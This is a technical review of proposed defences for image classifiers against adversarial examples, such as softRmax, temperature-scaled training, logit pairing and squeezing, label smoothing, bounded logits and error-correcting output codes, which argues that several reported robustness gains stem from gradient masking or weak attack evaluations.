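Wang and Loog deny that softRmax relies on gradient obfuscation. They define obfuscation as an unnecessarily rough loss surface, where an attack gets stuck in local optima. The surface in the example is smooth, so they are right by this definition.

The paper they cite for the problem, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), uses a broader definition, in which a defence masks gradients if it lacks useful gradients for generating adversarial examples. This includes defences built from differentiable operations if following the gradient does not lead to the highest loss overall. The authors reserve "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily causes masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) also defines masking as a reduction in the gradients'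 usefulness, whether or not the designer intended it. Under either definition, pushing an image into the tail when an adversarial example lies the other way is masking.

An attack can also fail on a smooth surface in other ways. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, give a one-dimensional example with an input at 0 that may move by up to 2 in either direction. Only a move to −2 changes the label, but the gradient of the margin points towards +2. The margin attack is meant to raise one logit and lower another, but at the starting point the second effect is much stronger and determines the gradient's direction. Ma and colleagues count this as a type of gradient masking that the usual tests for obfuscated gradients do not detect.

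Their results also give reason not to trust a single attack on the logit margin. Their proposed attack follows only one of the margin's two logits for the first part of each run, then the full margin. It lowered the measured robustness of six of 17 defences based on adversarial training by more than 2% compared with the best single attack tried before. For one of these networks, they show an image on which the attack can succeed by raising the true class's logit, which an attacker would normally try to lower.

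I think of the disagreement over softRmax as mostly verbal.

Whichever definition is used, the surface is smooth, the gradient leads some images away from the boundary, and those images may still have adversarial examples within ε. An attacker who knows this can use a different loss.

### The original experiments

Wang and Loog trained each of their networks twice, changing only the output function, and attacked both versions with FGSM and ten steps of BIM. They used a VGG-16 trained from random weights for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for CIFAR-100. The table gives their accuracy.

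| Images | Output function | Unaltered | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | BIM, ε = 0.1 | BIM, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | softmax | 96.8% | 48.3% | 53.5% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | softRmax | 97.8% | 75.6% | 69.7% | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | softmax | 80.3% | 17.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | softRmax | 80.3% | 49.9% | 44.3% | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | softmax | 61.4% | 11.2% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | softRmax | 61.0% | 19.3% | 9.1% | 2.2% |

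These are large gains with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The gap was even larger on a two-class task, telling 3s from 7s, where softmax had 0.24% accuracy under BIM at ε = 0.3 and softRmax had 66.24%. Wang and Loog also report that softRmax does better on the CIFAR sets than defences based on attention mechanisms, but they did not compare it with adversarial training.

Both attacks follow the same loss, so if it misdirects one, it will probably misdirect the other. Mahmood and colleagues saw this with their ballot classifiers, where masking affected PGD and its variants with adaptive step sizes and with momentum when they used cross-entropy. BIM also seems to have been a weak search in these tests. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, it left the softmax network with higher accuracy than FGSM did, although its ten steps should do at least as well as FGSM's one.

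The step size may be part of the reason. Wang and Loog's BIM takes T steps of size ε/T, so a pixel can reach the limit of ε only if every step moves it the same way. If the first three of ten steps go in the wrong direction, the pixel can end up at most 0.4ε from its starting value in the right direction. Raising T makes the steps smaller but doesn't increase the total distance a pixel can move.

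This weakens their main test for obfuscation, which was to run BIM on CIFAR-10 with very many steps. Accuracy levelled off much higher for softRmax than for softmax. But an image that the gradient sends outwards will still be classified correctly after any number of such steps, so one would also expect accuracy to level off well above zero if the attack were misdirected.

Tramèr and colleagues found the same settings, ten steps of ε/10, in the evaluation of a defence that combines several networks. Tripling the step size cut the defence's accuracy from 48% to 26%, and using 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeated runs and a different kind of attack then reduced it to zero.

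### The average-sample attack

To separate the effect of the tail from that of a wider margin, Wang and Loog designed an attack that uses no gradients. It computes the average image of each class and moves every image of class y towards a target class t:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathrm{Avg}_t - \mathrm{Avg}_y\big).$$

To make the network classify 3s as 8s, the attack applies the same change to every image of a 3. On MNIST, it was compared with two versions of a targeted gradient attack, one using the network itself and the other using a substitute network trained to imitate it.

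The white-box gradient attack was the strongest against softmax for all ten digits. It reduced average accuracy to 10.9%, compared with 25.0% for the average-sample attack and 33.4% for the substitute attack. Against softRmax, the average-sample attack did more damage than the white-box attack on eight of the ten digits. Average accuracy was 47.8% under the average-sample attack, 52.0% under the white-box attack and 62.6% under the substitute attack.

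The average-sample attack doesn't optimise its direction, so it should normally be weaker than the gradient attack. Wang and Loog had said beforehand that if it proved stronger against softRmax, the gradient attack must be failing on some images because of the tail. They therefore conclude that the conservative tail adds robustness. They rule out obfuscation because the attack through a substitute was weaker than the white-box attack.

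*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used guide to testing defences, leads to the opposite conclusion. It treats a white-box attack that does worse than a gradient-free one as strong evidence of gradient masking. A fixed shift that ignores both the network and the image found adversarial examples that the white-box attack had missed, so accuracy under the white-box attack overstated robustness. On this reading, the "robustness from conservativeness" is that measurement error. The substitute-model attack does not resolve the question, because such attacks can fail when the substitute imitates the network badly. It also beat the white-box attack on the digit 2, reducing accuracy to 50.4% compared with 54.0%, contrary to Wang and Loog's general statement.

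A third reading is that the robustness is partly obfuscation and partly real improvement. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests that high accuracy under white-box attacks, together with fair accuracy under black-box attacks, points to such a mixture. The average-sample attack offers some evidence of a real improvement. It does not use the network, so both networks were tested on the same altered digits if ε was the same. Under this attack, softRmax labelled 47.8% of the digits correctly and softmax 25.0%.

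It is unclear how much robustness would remain under a good attack. Using the gradient lowered the softmax network's accuracy from 25.0% to 10.9%. Nobody has reported a comparable search against the softRmax network that uses gradients without being drawn into the tail, so 47.8% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. These figures are also averages over target classes. An untargeted attack succeeds on an image if any of the nine targets works, so the share of images that survive all nine can be much lower.

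### The 2024 replication

Ingendaa (2024) repeated these experiments in *Analysis and exploration of polynomial activation function*, a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University with Loog as first supervisor. The thesis adds two further attacks and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes.

On CIFAR-10, ten steps of BIM at ε = 0.1 supported the original result, leaving softRmax with 51.0% accuracy and softmax with 6.3%. With 50 steps, softRmax fell to 26.3% and softmax to 0.6%. Ingendaa takes the remaining gap as a strong indication that softRmax does not rely on obfuscation. But softRmax lost nearly half of its measured accuracy under the longer attack, so ten steps had not been enough, and there is no evidence that 50 were. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats a large drop under a stronger attack as a sign of masking.

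The MNIST results showed the opposite pattern. Under FGSM, which takes one step, softRmax was more accurate than softmax at ε = 0.3, with 88.4% against 82.2%. Under BIM with ten steps, it was much less accurate, with 12.2% against 43.8% at ε = 0.3 and 59.3% against 92.3% at ε = 0.1.

The contrast between white-box and black-box results is clearest for the targeted attacks. Ingendaa used ε = 0.5 for the two greyscale datasets and 0.3 for the others.

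| Images | Output function | White-box | Substitute | Average-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | softmax | 58.2% | 84.1% | 92.7% |
| MNIST | softRmax | 82.5% | 85.5% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | softmax | 11.7% | 62.1% | 78.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | softRmax | 42.2% | 59.4% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | softmax | 12.3% | 44.1% | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | softRmax | 50.6% | 41.2% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | softmax | 12.2% | 13.7% | 47.7% |
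| CIFAR-100 | softRmax | 15.9% | 14.5% | 48.3% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial images made with a substitute network fooled the softRmax network more often than images made with its own gradients. Its white-box accuracy of 50.6% therefore overstated its robustness by at least nine points. The difference was in the same direction but smaller on CIFAR-100, while on Fashion-MNIST the white-box attack was clearly stronger. SoftRmax also lost its lead over softmax under the average-sample attack, where it was ten points behind on MNIST, nearly five behind on Fashion-MNIST, and level on the CIFAR sets.

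Both added attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label. DeepFool treats the decision boundary as roughly straight, computes the step that would reach it, and repeats this until the label changes. Ingendaa ran it on the raw logits, so neither output function could distort its gradients. The Boundary Attack uses only labels. The table gives the average size of the change relative to the size of the image, and larger numbers mean the network was harder to fool.

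| Images | Attack | softmax | softRmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepFool | 0.153 | 0.193 |
| MNIST | Boundary Attack | 0.132 | 0.104 |
| Fashion-MNIST | DeepFool | 0.044 | 0.051 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Boundary Attack | 0.043 | 0.046 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 0.016 | 0.080 |
| CIFAR-100 | DeepFool | 0.014 | 0.247 |

Under DeepFool, softRmax was more robust than softmax on every dataset, by a factor of five on CIFAR-10. The Boundary Attack reversed this ranking on MNIST. It fooled the softRmax network with changes about half the size of DeepFool's, but the changes it needed for the softmax network were only slightly smaller than DeepFool's. The comparison is rough, because Ingendaa ran DeepFool on 10,000 MNIST images and the Boundary Attack on 500. On the task of telling 3s from 7s, which network was more robust to the Boundary Attack depended on which of the two measures of size was used.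 The Boundary Attack did not produce usable results on the CIFAR datasets, where softRmax had its largest advantage under DeepFool.

Ingendaa concludes that softRmax is a suitable replacement for softmax where robustness against white-box attacks is crucial, but that the black-box results are too uncertain to recommend it generally. Ingendaa attributes the improvement to the polynomial tail and finds no support for the wider margin in the black-box experiments. Ingendaa acknowledges that these results do not meet the original paper's criteria for ruling out obfuscation, but doubts that obfuscation plays a part.

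This recommendation is hard to defend. White-box attackers can also use black-box attacks, so a network cannot be more robust against white-box attackers than against black-box attackers. If the advantage disappears under black-box attacks, it came from the choice of white-box attack.

The replication also has limits. Ingendaa had trouble training VGG-16 from random weights with either output function, and used a version pretrained on ImageNet instead. Wang and Loog had not stated the ε of their targeted attacks, so Ingendaa had to choose one, which may explain why the thesis's average-sample attack had so little effect. Ingendaa ran DeepFool on only 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 300 from CIFAR-100. The thesis also reports a white-box result for the 3s and 7s that exactly matches the original paper's BIM figures, probably because of a copying error.

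Ingendaa rescaled the pixels of each dataset to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and notes that Wang and Loog's published code does the same. An ε of 0.1 is therefore a tenth of a standard deviation. CIFAR-10's pixel values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so for that dataset an ε of 0.1 is about 6/255. Readers who take it for a tenth of the full brightness range, or about 26/255, will think the attacks were much stronger than they were.

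### Does training widen the margin?

The claim about the margin doesn't depend on attacks being misdirected. With softmax, training can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the weights, which makes confidence change more steeply at the boundary without moving the boundary. Once the probabilities are close to 1, the images hardly affect training, so a badly placed boundary stays where it is. softRmax keeps the logits near the class centres, so training can't keep lowering the loss by enlarging the weights. In Wang and Loog's examples on two small two-dimensional datasets, the boundary ends up further from the points with softRmax than with softmax.

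The argument has some force for a linear classifier, because the size of the logits on the training data limits the size of the weights. It is much weaker for a deep network, because limiting the size of the logits does not limit how quickly they change with the input. A deep network could map every cat picture to one centre and every dog picture to another, and switch between the two within a tiny distance of some cat picture. The logits would have a norm close to 1 throughout and the training loss would be almost zero, but that cat picture would be extremely easy to attack.

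Wang and Loog therefore measured the margin in trained networks. The logit margin alone won't do, because a network can double it by doubling all its logits. They divide the size m of the logits' gradient with respect to the input by the logit margin M, and call the result the magnitude-margin ratio:

$$R = \frac{m}{M}.$$

In the linear model used earlier, R is 0.05/3, or 0.0167. The label changes once ε reaches 1/(3,072R), which is 0.0195, as before. Halving R therefore doubles the ε an attacker needs, but dividing the logits by a temperature does not change R.

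On the test images of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the softRmax networks had clearly lower ratios. This is better evidence than the BIM results, because the ratio depends on the logits alone. But the ratio uses the gradient at the unaltered image and assumes that the logits keep changing at that rate. Training with softRmax favours nearly identical logits for all images of a class, which could make the logits almost flat around each image and steep a little further away. The ratio would then be low even if the boundary were close.

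DeepFool has a related weakness, since it also extrapolates from the local gradient. Where the logits are flat, it takes a very long step, and if that step crosses the boundary, DeepFool counts its whole length as the distance. This may have happened on MNIST, where the mean squared change was more than twice as large for softRmax as for softmax. A uniform 26% increase in the size of the changes would have raised it by only 59%. A minority of very large changes probably accounts for the rest, and medians would have been more informative than averages.

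The evidence for a wider margin is therefore strongest on CIFAR-10, where a fivefold difference under DeepFool agrees with the lower ratio, but no label-only attack has confirmed it. On MNIST, the ratio in the original paper favoured softRmax, while BIM and the Boundary Attack in the replication favoured softmax. The two papers trained different networks, so both findings could be correct, but if they are, softRmax does not reliably produce a wider margin.

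### Attacking the class centres

An adaptive attack on softRmax would be easy to write. softRmax always predicts the class whose centre is nearest to the logits, so an attacker can choose a wrong class $t$ and minimise $\|z(x')-e_t\|^2$. Unlike the softRmax loss, this distance never shrinks when the logits move away from all the centres, so minimising it does not push the logits into the tail.

Tramèr and colleagues used this approach on a similar defence. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained networks to place the features of each class around a preset centre, and reported much better robustness, even under strong adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that the original evaluation had turned the distances to these centres into logits and applied softmax cross-entropy. The largest logit was typically near 0 and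 the others near −200, which resembled defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 24% to 18%. When they instead minimised the squared distance to each wrong centre in turn, accuracy fell below 0.5% at ε = 0.031, about 8/255.

That result doesn't necessarily carry over, because the two losses differ and the extreme logits in Pang and colleagues' networks would not occur in a network whose logits have a norm of about 1. But both defences predict the nearest centre, and both had looked robust under attacks that involved the centres only indirectly, through cross-entropy.

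No AutoAttack result or other adaptive evaluation of softRmax seems to have been published. Searching arXiv and the web for the name turns up only the original paper and Ingendaa's thesis, though an evaluation under another name could exist. A small experiment would fill the gap. It would train the CIFAR-10 network with both output functions and attack the logit margin and the centres of the wrong classes, using a step size that lets the search reverse direction. It would also include an attack that uses only predicted labels.

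## Training with high temperatures or constrained logits

An output function that preserves the order of the logits cannot change a trained network's labels. When it is part of the training loss, however, it determines how strongly each image influences the weights, and so affects the decision boundary. An image's influence in a two-class network is proportional to the wrong class's probability. If one image has a logit margin of 1 and another a margin of 10, this probability is 0.27 for the first and 0.000045 for the second at T = 1, so the first has about 5,900 times as much influence. At T = 100 the probabilities are 0.498 and 0.475, so the two images have almost equal influence. The boundary then depends less on the few images close to it and more on the bulk of each class.

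Training with high temperatures or constrained logits may or may not make the network harder to attack. Raina and colleagues trained text classifiers at T = 200 and found a modest gain in robustness that remained even after recalibration. Researchers have claimed much larger gains for image classifiers.

### How a training temperature changes the weights

With a temperature in the loss, the gradient for the weights θ has the same form as the one an attack follows for the input:

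$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_\theta (z_i - z_y).$$

With plain stochastic gradient descent, the factor 1/T applies in full and shortens each training step. The Adam optimiser cancels most of it by dividing each update by the recent size of the gradient. As in an attack, a low temperature puts nearly all of the gradient's weight on the wrong class with the highest logit, and a high temperature spreads it almost evenly over the wrong classes.

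Training at a high temperature also leads to larger logits, as in defensive distillation. For example, an image might have logits of 20, 0 and 0, with the first class correct. At T = 1, the wrong classes have a combined probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, so training on that image has practically stopped. At T = 100, their combined probability is 0.62. The gradient on the correct class's logit is divided by T, but its size is still 0.0062, so training continues to separate the logits.

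Once the logits have grown by a factor of T, the loss is the same as in an ordinary network, and the gradient is again concentrated on the hard images and the incorrect classes with the largest logits. The temperature therefore mostly affects the course of training. It also leaves the network with larger logits, unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, limits their growth.

### Temperatures from 0.1 to 100

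Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained two kinds of image classifier at eight temperatures. They trained a ResNet-50 from random weights with stochastic gradient descent, and used Adam to fine-tune a small vision transformer pretrained on a large version of ImageNet. They used the temperature only in training and ran all tests and attacks at T = 1. The attacks were 20 steps of PGD and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, both with an L∞ limit of 8/255. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

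| Training T | ResNet, unaltered | ResNet, PGD | ResNet, Carlini–Wagner | Transformer, PGD | Transformer, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.1% | 0% | 27.8% | 0% | 26.1% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 0% | 19.2% | 0% | 31.7% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 0.6% | 39.8% | 89.1% | 31.9% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 91.1% | 43.4% | 97.1% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 94.3% | 37.3% | 97.9% | 38.3% |

The small gains on unaltered images are probably real, since no attack was involved. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet's accuracy rose from 74.6% at T = 1 to 78.3% at T = 30, and its accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise rose from 46.5% to 50.2%. The pretrained transformer did not show this gain. Xuan and colleagues checked whether a smaller learning rate could explain the difference on CIFAR-10. With a tenth of the usual rate, the network trained at T = 50 still ended up more accurate than those trained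 at T = 0.5 and T = 1. So the higher temperature changed the decision boundary in a way that improved ordinary accuracy.

At T = 100, however, PGD lowered the ResNet's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Xuan and colleagues explain this using what they call the error-prone class, the wrong class that an image most resembles. An untargeted attack on cross-entropy normally pushes the image toward that class. They found that networks trained at higher temperatures placed an image's features at more nearly equal distances from all the wrong classes, though the trend reversed at extreme temperatures. They argue that when no wrong class is clearly closest, the attack pushes the image toward all of them at once and makes little progress.

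Xuan and colleagues also concede that the networks do not resist targeted attacks. This largely rules out robustness, because any image that a targeted attack turns into the wrong class is an adversarial example. An attacker who would accept any wrong label can try all nine as targets. The researchers describe their result as robustness to untargeted attacks, and they exclude attacks that select a target class while running, naming the DLR attack and FAB. Both are part of AutoAttack, so this definition excludes half of the standard test.

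### Equal rivals or a saturated softmax

Enlarged logits are a simpler explanation for the PGD figures. When a network trained at T = 100 is attacked at T = 1, its softmax saturates, as a distilled network's does, and the attack has almost no gradient to follow. Xuan and colleagues ran the attacks at T = 1 so that the temperature would not weaken the gradient, but PGD uses only the gradient's signs, which the factor 1/T does not change. Attacking at the training temperature would have avoided the saturation.

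If this explanation is right, accuracy under PGD should jump suddenly, because the gradient vanishes once the gaps between logits pass about 100. If a typical gap were 8 at T = 1, multiplying it by 10 would give 80, which is small enough for PGD to still have a gradient to follow, but multiplying it by 30 would give 240, which is too large. The ResNet's accuracy under PGD rose from 0.6% at T = 10 to 91.1% at T = 30. The transformer's accuracy jumped before T = 10, perhaps because Adam let its logits grow faster.

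In the examples that Xuan and colleagues plot, PGD hardly changed the logits of networks trained at high temperatures. They take this as a sign of robustness, but the logits would also hardly change if PGD had no gradient to follow and so barely altered the image.

Saturation also undermines the argument about equal distances. Xuan and colleagues rescaled each network's distances to a common range to compare networks, but softmax depends on the absolute differences between logits. Wrong-class logits of 200 and 190 look nearly equal relative to a true-class logit of 500. At T = 1, softmax still gives the first about 22,000 times the weight of the second, so the gradient would direct the attack toward the first class if it did not round to zero.

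Two simple experiments could distinguish between the explanations. The first is to divide the logits by the training temperature and run PGD again. If accuracy collapses, the earlier attack was failing because of saturation. The second is to train a network with only two classes at T = 100. The argument about equal wrong classes does not apply to this network because it has only one wrong class for each input, but saturation would still stop PGD.

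The smaller gain under the Carlini–Wagner attack, from 19.2% to 37.3%, may not reflect real robustness. The attack works on the logits, so it should not suffer from saturation, but it was not at full strength. It left the ordinary ResNet with 19.2% accuracy, whereas PGD with the same limit left none. At T = 10, the ResNet's Carlini–Wagner accuracy doubled to 39.8%, although PGD found adversarial examples for nearly every image. Carlini–Wagner accuracy can therefore rise by 20 points in a network with almost no robustness. The transformer showed the reverse pattern at T = 10, where PGD accuracy rose by 89 points and Carlini–Wagner accuracy did not change. On CIFAR-100, the transformer's Carlini–Wagner accuracy was 32.0% at T = 1 and 31.8% at T = 100.

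### Adding a temperature to adversarial training

Xuan and colleagues also tried a temperature together with adversarial training, in what they call preliminary experiments. For an image $x$ and its altered version $x'$, the loss was

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(z(x)/T,\;y\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(z(x'),\;y\big),$$

so the temperature applied only to the unaltered image. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, PGD accuracy rose from 42.6% at T = 1 to 49.2% at T = 70, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.7% to 84.3%. The rise was not steady, since T = 10 gave 41.0%.

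At T = 100, the combination reached 48.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 94.3% without adversarial training. Adversarial training is one of the few defences that has held up, so it is unlikely to have halved the network's robustness. Saturation explains the drop. The second term of the loss has no temperature, so it doesn't push the logits to grow a hundredfold. The softmax is then less saturated, and PGD has a usable gradient again.

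For the same reason, the gain of 6.5 points is more credible than the earlier figures. But it may have little to do with softer probabilities. At T = 70, the factor 1/T limits the gradient from any unaltered image to 1/70 on each logit, so the network learns almost entirely from the altered images. Mądry and colleagues' original method used only altered images. Comparison with a network trained without the first term would show whether the temperature adds anything. The experiment also lacks a targeted or logit-based attack, repeated runs and a second dataset. These gaps matter because Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

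### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

Several earlier proposals tried to keep the logits small or similar instead. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a term to the loss that penalises differences between the logits of two images. In adversarial logit pairing, the two are an image and its altered version:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(z(x),\, z(x')\big),$$

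where D is a distance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On ImageNet they reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box PGD, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. They also proposed two cheaper methods that need no altered images. Clean logit pairing applies the penalty to pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits directly.

About four months after the ImageNet result, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released model with the same limit of 16/255 and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. The attack made the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. Just raising the number of PGD steps in the original test code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy substantially, and the final attack used up to 1,000 steps. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged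 the result but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased models.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested all three methods in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained the networks for the two methods that need less computation themselves, because no official versions existed. Their strongest attack used more and larger steps, with 10,000 random starting points per image on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

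| Training method | MNIST, default PGD | MNIST, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, default PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training, half the images altered | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |

The two methods that need little compute gave almost no robustness. Their loss surfaces had many local peaks, and PGD found a misclassified input only when it happened to start from a favorable point. This masking comes from the weights rather than from saturation, so removing the softmax would not eliminate it.

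Adversarial logit pairing kept a 3.4-point lead over adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether even this lead was real or came from a distorted loss surface. On Tiny ImageNet, adding the pairing term to full adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by only 0.2 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.2 points.

Mosbach and colleagues also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the loss at randomly shifted inputs. On MNIST, the network trained with logit squeezing kept 54.1% accuracy under SPSA but only 5.0% under their strongest PGD attack. A network can therefore withstand an attack that uses no exact gradients even though nearly every image has an adversarial example.

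### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the training targets from 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others by sharing a fraction α of the probability equally among all K classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by log 91, or about 4.5, so training no longer rewards ever larger gaps between logits.

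Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, asked whether such methods could replace adversarial training. They started from a linear estimate of the smallest L∞ change that turns class y into class j:

$$\varepsilon_{\min} \approx \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_1}.$$

The numerator is the logit gap and the denominator is how fast an attacker can close it. Wang and Loog's magnitude-margin ratio makes the same comparison, but inverted. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the formula predicted that 55.0% of images would survive an attack at 8/255, and 55.6% survived a one-step attack on the logits. The formula was much less accurate on MNIST, where it predicted that 56.7% would survive but 95.4% did.

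Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training on MNIST reduces the logit gap but reduces the denominator much more. Label smoothing alone shrank both together and slightly lowered robustness, which is direct evidence that lower confidence does not bring robustness by itself. When they also added random Gaussian noise to the training images, the denominator fell much further. On CIFAR-10, they reported about 50% accuracy under white-box iterative attacks using label smoothing or logit squeezing with noise, compared with about 47% for adversarial training.

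Mosbach and colleagues' results from a year earlier cast doubt on this claim. Shafahi and colleagues trained one of their MNIST networks with logit squeezing of strength 0.5 and noise of standard deviation 0.5, and it kept 72.4% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. Mosbach and colleagues had used nominally the same two settings for the network in the table above, whose accuracy fell from 70.6% under 40 steps to 5.0% under their strongest attack. Attacking the logits barely changed the accuracy of Shafahi and colleagues' network, which was still 72.4%. This is more consistent with a rough loss surface than with a saturated softmax, and random restarts would be the natural next test.

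### Bounded logits

In *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) limited the logits with a fixed function placed just before softmax. They first showed why a standard choice such as tanh fails. Tanh bounds the logits, but the loss still falls as its inputs grow, so training enlarges the inputs instead. In their CIFAR-10 tests, networks with small logits but large inputs to tanh were easy to attack.

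Their replacement, the bounded logit function, is

$$g(u) = 2\big(u\,\sigma(u) + \sigma(u) - u\,\sigma(u)^2\big) - 1, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The function g(u) looks like tanh near zero, but it peaks at about 1.2 when u is about 2.4 and then falls back towards 1. The logit is g(u) times a fixed constant, so the loss is lowest when u is about 2.4 for the correct class and about −2.4 for the others, and training doesn't push u beyond these values.

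As with softRmax, the loss rises again beyond this point, and an attack may follow it outwards. Kanai and colleagues recognised this problem, so they substituted tanh in the trained networks, generated PGD examples on these modified networks, and tested the examples on the original networks. Without adversarial training, these examples were more effective than direct PGD at perturbation limits above 10/255, but not at lower limits. With adversarial training, they had no advantage. This rules out the sloping tail as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out a rough loss surface like the one that logit squeezing produces.

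They therefore also used SPSA and the Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Method | SPSA | Square Attack | SPSA, with adversarial training | Square Attack, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% | 56.6% | 54.5% |
| Logit squeezing | 23.5% | 20.1% | 56.8% | 55.4% |
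| Label smoothing | 24.9% | 27.6% | 56.6% | 55.6% |
| Bounded logit function | 23.4% | 31.7% | 58.7% | 53.8% |

Without adversarial training, every method greatly slowed the Square Attack. This suggests that the methods changed the networks in some way that isn't specific to gradients, but it doesn't show how many adversarial examples remain. Logit squeezing kept 20.1% accuracy under the Square Attack and only 1.7% under Mosbach and colleagues' strongest PGD attack, although the PGD attack allowed perturbations twice as large. Kanai and colleagues chose the strength of each method separately for each attack, so two figures in the same table row can come from different networks. With adversarial training, the bounded function raised accuracy by two points under SPSA and lowered it slightly under the Square Attack.

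Kanai and colleagues also found smaller weights with the bounded function. The average operator norm of the convolutional layers, which limits how much a layer can amplify a change in its input, was 11.2 with the function and 19.6 without it. As in the formula for the smallest change, a smaller norm helps only if the logit gap shrinks by less than the norm does. No one else seems to have re-evaluated the function, and Kanai and colleagues leave open why small logits should improve robustness.

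### Codewords and preset centres

Other proposals replace the one-score-per-class output. In an error-correcting output code, each class has a codeword, a string of zeros and ones. Separate classifiers each predict one bit, and the label is the class whose codeword is nearest. If the codewords are far apart, a few wrong bits do not change the label. In *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, Verma and Swami (2019) claimed that this makes the probabilities more meaningful and the model more robust without reducing ordinary accuracy. They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255.

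Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because the method still had nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that limit lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network can give the grey image only one label, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy is at most 10%. The code applied a sigmoid to each classifier's output, then a logarithm, then softmax, and the attack's cross-entropy added another logarithm, which made the computation numerically very unstable. Removing the sigmoid and the first logarithm and attacking the logit margin reduced accuracy at ε = 0.031 to below 20%. Targeting every wrong class, with five random starts each, reduced it to below 5%.

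Pang and colleagues chose preset class centres because softmax training can keep lowering its loss by moving features further out, spreading them thinly. Their Max-Mahalanobis loss is the squared distance from an image's features to the correct centre, with the centres as far apart as possible. They expected dense clusters to help because each image would have many neighbours of its own class.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reported 24.8% accuracy under 50 steps of untargeted PGD, compared with 3.6% for softmax training. With random centres instead of the optimal ones, accuracy was 18.4%. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on the wrong centres reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%.

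The two papers describe the original tests differently. Tramèr and colleagues say the tests lacked an adaptive attack and relied on softmax cross-entropy. Pang and colleagues describe adaptive attacks that used the distances directly, including one that minimised the distance to a target centre, and report 26.6% accuracy under 50 steps of that attack. Trying all nine wrong centres probably explains part of the difference, since an image counts as robust only if every attempt fails. The untargeted attack only maximised the distance from the correct centre, which can move the features outwards without moving them closer to a wrong centre.

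### Learned codewords in 2025

Chou and Chen (2025), in *Contrastive ECOC*, revived output codes by letting the network learn the codewords from the data. On CIFAR-10, one version raised accuracy under FGSM from 4.6% to 40.8%, but its accuracy under PGD was only 3.2%. A second version reached 14.5% under PGD and 21.9% under FGSM, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.3% to 84.3%. On a set of traffic signs, the second version's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92% to 57.9%.

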